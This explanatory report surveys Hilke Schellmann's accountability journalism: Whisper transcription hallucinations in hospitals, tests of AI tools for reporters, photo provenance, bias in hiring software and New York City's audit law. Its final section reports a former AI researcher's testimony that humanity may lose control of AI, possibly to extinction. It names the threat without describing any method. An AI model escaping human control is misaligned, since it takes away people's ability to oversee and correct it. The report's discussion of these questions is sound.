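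Those numbers conflict with the paper's 1.4% less than they seem to, because they are based on whole transcripts and the 1.4% is based on clips of about ten seconds. At 1.4% per clip, an hour of audio would contain about five invented passages, so almost every long transcript would have at least one. This is only a rough estimate, and the rate in the December retest would produce far fewer.

The story focused mainly on medicine. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains," but more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits. The tool erased the original audio, for what Nabla called data safety reasons, so nobody could later check a transcript against the recording.

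OpenAI told AP that it appreciated the researchers' findings, uses such feedback in its updates and continually studies how to reduce hallucinations. It told PBS that it took the issue seriously (*What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions*). Nabla said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It also said clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

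The AP story documents that hospitals used a Whisper-based tool and that Whisper makes things up, including a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics," but it does not document a fabrication in a patient's record. Burke and Schellmann wrote that the effect on patients was hard to know because the visits are confidential, and with the audio gone, they could hardly have found out. NYU Journalism now goes slightly further than AP did, crediting Schellmann with breaking the story that Whisper fabricates text, "including in hospitals."

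Schellmann was reporting on a subject she had helped to research, and the story disclosed this only in part. The version ABC News carried includes notes that the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network was a partner in the story and had partly funded the academic study, and that AP licenses part of its archive to OpenAI. Neither note mentions that Schellmann co-wrote the study. The article attributes the research to "computer scientists" in one place and to two of her co-authors, Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane, elsewhere, so a reader could mistake it for two studies. It also omits the December retest, in which most of the errors had disappeared.

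Her expertise surely improved the story, and much of its evidence came from people outside the study. Anyone who looks up the paper can see her name on it. Still, readers would have learned from one more sentence that a reporter was citing her own work, which matters more than who paid for the study.

NYU Journalism also says the investigation inspired a storyline on *The Pitt*, HBO's hospital drama. It names no episode and quotes nobody from the show, so the claim is unconfirmed. Schellmann wrote about medicine again in February 2026 in "AI enters the exam room," an article for Scientific American.

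### Later work on Whisper

Other researchers have since tested Whisper on audio without speech, where any words it produces are invented. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues fed it noises and natural sounds. A recent version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of the inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate depends heavily on the recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same version on another set of non-speech clips. They cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% by another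 method.

These experiments fit the idea that silence and noise trigger the inventions, and they indicate that much of the problem can be fixed. They provide little evidence about ordinary conversation, so they neither confirm nor refute the 1.4% figure.

Other developers' speech models also have this problem. In the tests for *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them wrote text for between 25% and 36% of files that contained only noise. Whisper's faults can also spread to speech models trained on its transcripts, as some have been, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

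In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), Schellmann and her four co-authors extended their earlier research by comparing six services. All six made more errors with speakers who have aphasia than with a control group. Rev AI did best, with a word error rate of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group. Microsoft did worst, with 17% and 9%. The researchers also asked seven people with aphasia how they want software to transcribe them, for instance whether it should keep a stutter. They argue that auditors should not rely on the word error rate alone, since it does not distinguish misheard words from invented ones.

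### AI tools for reporters

In August 2025 Schellmann applied the method to her own profession. She had noticed that journalists chose AI tools by playing around with them. For CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), she designed a more systematic test with colleagues at NYU, Sloane's lab at the University of Virginia and MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps people obtain public records. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work.

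The first task was to summarize local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. The team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Perplexity Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro six prompts, ran each prompt five times and compared the results with human-written summaries. For summaries of about 200 words, every tool except Gemini beat the human versions, with almost no hallucinations. The plainest prompt, "Give me a short summary of this document," produced the most accurate results.

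In summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots included only about half the facts in the human versions and hallucinated more. But people took three to four hours to write each long summary, while the chatbots took about a minute. Schellmann recommended using the tools for short summaries, with a human fact-check, and advised against publishing the long ones they produced.

The second task was to find research related to a scientific paper, which science reporters need to judge whether a new finding matters. The team gave four award-winning papers to Elicit, Semantic Scholar, ResearchRabbit, Inciteful and Consensus, and compared each tool's suggestions with the papers' own citations. Semantic Scholar once found about 50% of the cited papers. Otherwise, most tools found less than 6%, and often none. Results also differed between tools, and most tools gave different results when the team repeated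 the test a few days later.

Schellmann called these tools "more hype than help." Only Perplexity and Consensus responded to her questions. Perplexity said it did not claim to be 100% accurate. Consensus's chief executive, Eric Olson, said its product was meant to speed up literature reviews and that he would not expect it to outperform people who wrote award-winning papers.

Olson has a point. Two good scientists writing about the same question would cite different papers, so a low overlap does not prove that a tool's suggestions were bad. The changing results are more worrying, since the research had not changed in those few days. Four papers is also a very small sample, as Schellmann acknowledged. Even so, the article met a need. She told Ali (2026), for *CITP’s Hilke Schellmann Studies AI’s Impact on Facts, Society*, that many editors had written to her because their organizations wanted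 them to use AI but they did not know which tools to pick.

### Products that change

Tests like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT-5 in the same month that CJR published the results for ChatGPT-4o. Academic studies take much longer to publish. The six-service comparison appeared in June 2026 but used transcripts from October 2023, and Google has since replaced its model from that test. A buyer therefore can't use a bad result from 2023 to judge the current product.

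A company can also make further testing harder. Until June 2021, anyone could drag a photo onto Microsoft's demonstration page and see the photo's raciness score. After the reporters told Microsoft what they had found, the page changed, and they needed an account and some code to continue testing.

The personality audit cost about $3,000 in subscriptions, and the team released its code, so someone else could rerun it on the current products. *Careless Whisper* also made its transcripts and labels public. Employers are much less open. Schellmann told Ali that human resources leaders had confided to her that their companies quietly dropped tools after finding problems like those in her book. They kept silent for fear of lawsuits, she said, and other companies went on buying the same products.

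## What is her role now, and what does she argue about AI?

NYU promoted Schellmann from assistant to associate professor sometime between March 2021 and January 2026, when Ali interviewed her. She spent her 2025–2026 sabbatical at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) as a Visiting Professional and is now a Visiting Research Collaborator there, according to NYU Journalism. She also co-founded the Initiative for Technology, Society and Journalism, according to her Tech Policy Press biography, which gives no date or description. In fall 2026 she was Business Journalist in Residence at the University of Florida, a visiting role for business and economics reporters.

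### Age bias and new books

Schellmann has been working with Aleksandra Korolova, a Princeton faculty member, to study whether résumé screeners discriminate by age. She told Ali that many people wonder about this but there is very little research on it. Her personality audit could not answer the question because none of its participants was over 40. NYU Journalism's list of her work does not yet include any results from the study with Korolova.

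She is also planning several books on AI accountability. One, about how AI is changing journalism, grew out of her CJR test of reporting tools. She thinks investigative reporters need a toolkit for using AI safely. She is considering whether software could check claims against a list of approved sources. That could save fact-checkers time, but someone would have to choose the sources, and she argues in her latest report that this is getting harder.

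### *Holding the Line*

In early July 2026, a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral. Detection tools eventually caught it, because some AI generators embed an invisible watermark in their pictures. A few days later, McConnell's office released a real photograph, and no tool could prove it was genuine. In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (2026), Schellmann and Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs CITP's technology policy clinic, use the episode to introduce a longer report they published with five co-authors on July 30.

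In the report *Holding the Line*, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) drew on a one-day workshop at NYU that June with journalists, researchers and technologists. They argue that faking is easy, checking is slow, and dismissing a true report as fake is very easy. Schellmann had already made the point about dismissing true reports in Quartz in 2017.

They separate three things people often call fact-checking. Authentication means confirming that an item is genuine, for instance that a photo came from a camera rather than an image generator. Verification means confirming that what it appears to show is true. Transparency means showing the audience how the reporters worked. Their example is a photo of an alleged Iranian missile fragment at a school. Authentication could establish that the photo was real, but not that the fragment came from an Iranian missile, so reporters at The New York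 Times consulted experts to verify its origin. Transparency would mean explaining those steps in the article.

One way to authenticate a picture is content provenance, a record attached to a photo or video that shows where it came from and how it was edited. A leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), backed by Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and some newsrooms. A C2PA camera attaches the record, called a manifest, when it takes the picture, and later edits update it or add another. Ideally, a reader could trace the picture back to the camera.

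An engineer from a North American news organization told the workshop how this had gone in practice. The software that imports the photos deleted the manifest until the newsroom persuaded the vendor to fix it. The archive's vendor had recently moved its product to the cloud, and staff thought the new version was deleting manifests too, but it wasn't. The content management system, which publishes the articles, doesn't support C2PA, so the manifest still disappears before any reader sees the photo. Even if that vendor fixes the problem, many social media platforms strip such data from the pictures they distribute.

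The newsroom can therefore trace its own photos, but its readers still have to trust it. Another long-established organization declined to use C2PA because it considered its reputation a better guarantee. Schellmann and colleagues think the standard might help local newsrooms more, if their audiences understand it. A manifest can also reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source. Some photographers therefore use cameras without the standard in hostile places, and their pictures arrive "looking the least verified."

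The engineer spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not identify the speaker, so outsiders can't check the account, and it covers only one newsroom. But the faults are ordinary and specific, and they arose in products the newsroom buys from other companies, so other newsrooms will probably have similar ones. The authors sensibly ask early adopters to publish their experiences.

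Some of their other advice is harder to follow. Reporters at the workshop complained that a detection tool might give a 70% probability that a picture is not AI-generated, when they and their audiences want a yes or no. The authors want technologists to build such tools with reporters, which would surely help, but a plain yes or no would hide the uncertainty that the McConnell photograph exposed. Transparency also has a drawback, because readers tend to trust an article less when a newsroom discloses that it used AI, according to research the authors cite.

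### How bad are hiring tools?

Schellmann's view of hiring software has changed little since *The Algorithm*. She told Ali that many early tools automated already flawed processes and brought in old or new bias, and that there was little oversight. Her book could not show how common such failures were, but two investigations published in 2026 provide some of that evidence.

The larger one concerns pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. For each job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the games, then trains a model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They applied the four-fifths rule, which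 US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. A job fails if the software recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most recommended group and the gap is statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all jobs pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Jobs that failed the test | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those jobs | 25.9% | 14.7% |
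| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

When all the jobs are pooled, pymetrics passes easily, as its own researchers had reported earlier. The problem appears only when each job is tested separately, as US guidelines intend. Some models failed even though pymetrics tried harder than most vendors to prevent bias. It tries to remove bias from every model before using it, and outside researchers whom it funded had confirmed this for seven models.

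The study also found a harm that Schellmann could not have found by testing products one at a time. Among people who applied to ten jobs through pymetrics, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other employers. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 jobs to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. But even the least successful person in the simulation got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models.

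These results support Schellmann on bias, with some limits. About nine in ten jobs passed the four-fifths rule, and failing it is grounds for an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. Most applicants did not state their race, and the records come from one vendor and are at least four years old. The researchers also had no data on job performance, so they could not test whether the games pick good employees, which is her other complaint.

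The study also doesn't show that people would choose more fairly. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, states that the tools "increase racial bias," but the study did not compare the same employers with and without the software. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of jobs. That is not far below the 10.6% of jobs that failed for Black applicants in this study, though the two studies measured different things and some of the companies in the earlier one probably used software too.

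The second investigation's methods are closer to Schellmann's own. For *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International tested two recruitment products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It posted ten identical job listings and sent each one the same résumé under a different test name. Both products gave identical résumés different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to separate an interview from a rejection.

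Both products also rated résumés higher when ChatGPT had written them from the job description, even though these résumés left out the names of the applicant's employers and universities. Two products and a handful of résumés are too few to represent the market, and Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version. Still, a screener that gives different results for the same document has the same basic defect as the personality software Schellmann helped to audit in 2022.

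The vendors' best argument is the volume of applications. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase receives 1.5 million a year, according to *AI Is Taking Over This Crucial Part of the Recruiting Process* (Shibu, 2026). Stanford HAI reports that companies get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. Volume justifies fast screening, as Schellmann accepts, but it doesn't show whether a particular product screens well. The call-center study of chatbot interviews is better evidence for the vendors, and Bommasani and colleagues cite other research in which employers who followed an algorithm found better or less conventional candidates. Some tools probably work, but an employer choosing between them usually has little evidence beyond the vendors' own claims.

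### From scores to avatars

In January 2024 Schellmann told Knight Science Journalism that the predictive models in most hiring tools had barely changed in about five years and "just come in different packages." That was a fair description of the products in her book, but the technology has since changed. Talenteria, for example, uses ChatGPT for some of its screening. By January 2026 she was also talking about avatars, computer-generated figures that interview applicants on screen. Shibu describes a man who expected a person to interview him for a senior job and found an avatar named Sophie instead. In *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, Maurer (2026) tells human resources managers that AI interviewers are among the fastest-growing products in workplace technology.

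Unlike a recorded interview, an interview with an avatar gives the interviewer a face, which may affect how applicants see the process. Researchers in Munich and Lund had about 220 people take a short simulated interview to see how the avatar's appearance affected their view of the decision. The title of TUM's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color* indicates that it did. The study concerns how fair the process seems to applicants, not whether it is fair.

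Applicants have begun to use AI too. Recruiters told Semafor that some candidates now send an avatar with their own face and voice to a first interview (*AI avatars enter the job interview*, 2026). Schellmann's newest argument is about an arms race between applicants who write applications with AI and employers who screen them with AI. She was to describe it in a talk at the University of Florida, according to the university's *Investigative journalist Hilke Schellmann to speak at UF Nov. 17 on AI* (2026). She fears that employers will stop trusting applications and hire through personal contacts, which would shut out good candidates who don't have any.

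The first part of this is convincing, because if screeners prefer résumés written by ChatGPT, as Privacy International found, applicants have little reason to write their own. The move to personal contacts is plausible but so far a prediction. It is also gloomier than her view in 2024, when she told Knight Science Journalism that AI was leading companies to rely less on credentials and more on skills.

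### New York City's hiring law

Schellmann wants lawmakers to require vendors to disclose their training data and publish technical reports. She also wants government agencies to test tools used for high-stakes decisions, including in policing, credit and criminal sentencing. She doesn't expect technology companies to solve these problems, and told Ali that society has to work out how to use AI in the public interest.

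She first publicly argued for legislation on March 17, 2021, in a New York Times opinion article, "We Need Laws to Take On Racism and Sexism in Hiring Technology." Her co-authors were Julia Stoyanovich, an NYU computer scientist who also worked on the personality audit, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. At the time, Schellmann was also covering the same products as a reporter.

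The New York City Council was then considering a bill that would make vendors audit their hiring tools for bias. According to Keller (2021), in *Op-ed Proposes Measures to Mitigate Bias in the Use of A.I.*, the three also wanted the law to cover every automated hiring tool in the city and to require that applicants be told in advance how a tool would screen them and that audit results be public. Fast Company's *We don’t need weak laws governing AI in hiring*, from April 2021, instead called for a moratorium on the tools, arguing that auditing "isn’t yet ready for prime time".

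The Council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 that November, according to Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring*, and it took effect in July 2023 as Local Law 144. Employers must have an independent auditor check each tool every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law therefore required, at least formally, the notices and public results that Schellmann and her co-authors wanted.

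They did not get the broad scope. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment. An employer can often decide for itself that its software falls outside that definition. According to OnLabor, Givens's organization argued that the Council had also weakened the audit and notice requirements before the vote.

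The audits also compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity, which leaves out disability and age. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audit" for this reason. The audits don't check whether a tool picks good employees either, so the random number generator that Schellmann offers employers as a free alternative would probably pass. Pymetrics might pass too, because the city's sample calculation appears to pool data from different jobs and employers, and pooling hides pymetrics' failures.

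Researchers checked 267 employers and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Some of the other employers may not use software that the law covers, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. But the researchers suspected that companies were withholding bad results, because publishing an audit that shows bias could invite a lawsuit, which may be a bigger risk than ignoring the law.

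Enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective," DLA Piper reports. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they reviewed the same 32.

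The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money, more staff and a tougher commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so the agency will have to divide its new investigators between those areas and the hiring law.

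New York's experience suggests disclosure achieves little when each company decides whether it has anything to disclose. Government testing would avoid that problem, though Selinger's objection that vendors keep updating their products still applies. Bommasani and colleagues suggest legislators consider making vendors open their data to researchers, as the European Union does with very large online platforms. This requirement looks like the most useful addition to Schellmann's list. Their study was possible only because pymetrics volunteered its records, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

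### Is artificial general intelligence a distraction?

In the January 2026 interview, Schellmann also said that the hype around artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is "a distraction" from how AI is already changing people's lives and work.

Some people who have built these systems strongly disagree. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a New York City Council hearing on AI held on October 5, 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that AI with the wrong goals could be a greater threat than China's rapid progress in AI.

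Schellmann was objecting to hype, and a company that talks about future superhuman machines may well avoid questions about the product it sells today. But exaggeration by companies does not make the danger small, and researchers who have left those companies are not obviously promoting them.

The disagreement is also about evidence. Schellmann tests a product, finds where it fails and publishes the result. That works in hiring because an employer can drop a bad screener, as some quietly have. This method would be much less useful if the first clear failure were irreversible, which is the best reason to take Coxon's warning seriously before there is proof. But his "more likely than not" is a personal judgment, and no simple experiment can check it the way reading German to an interview program checked the vendor's claims.

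Lawmakers can consider both concerns. The Council heard from Coxon and from advocates for workers on the same day, and Schellmann's proposal for government testing could be extended to the systems that worry Coxon. But her complaint has some force for an agency like Levine's, which has limited staff and has barely enforced its hiring law.
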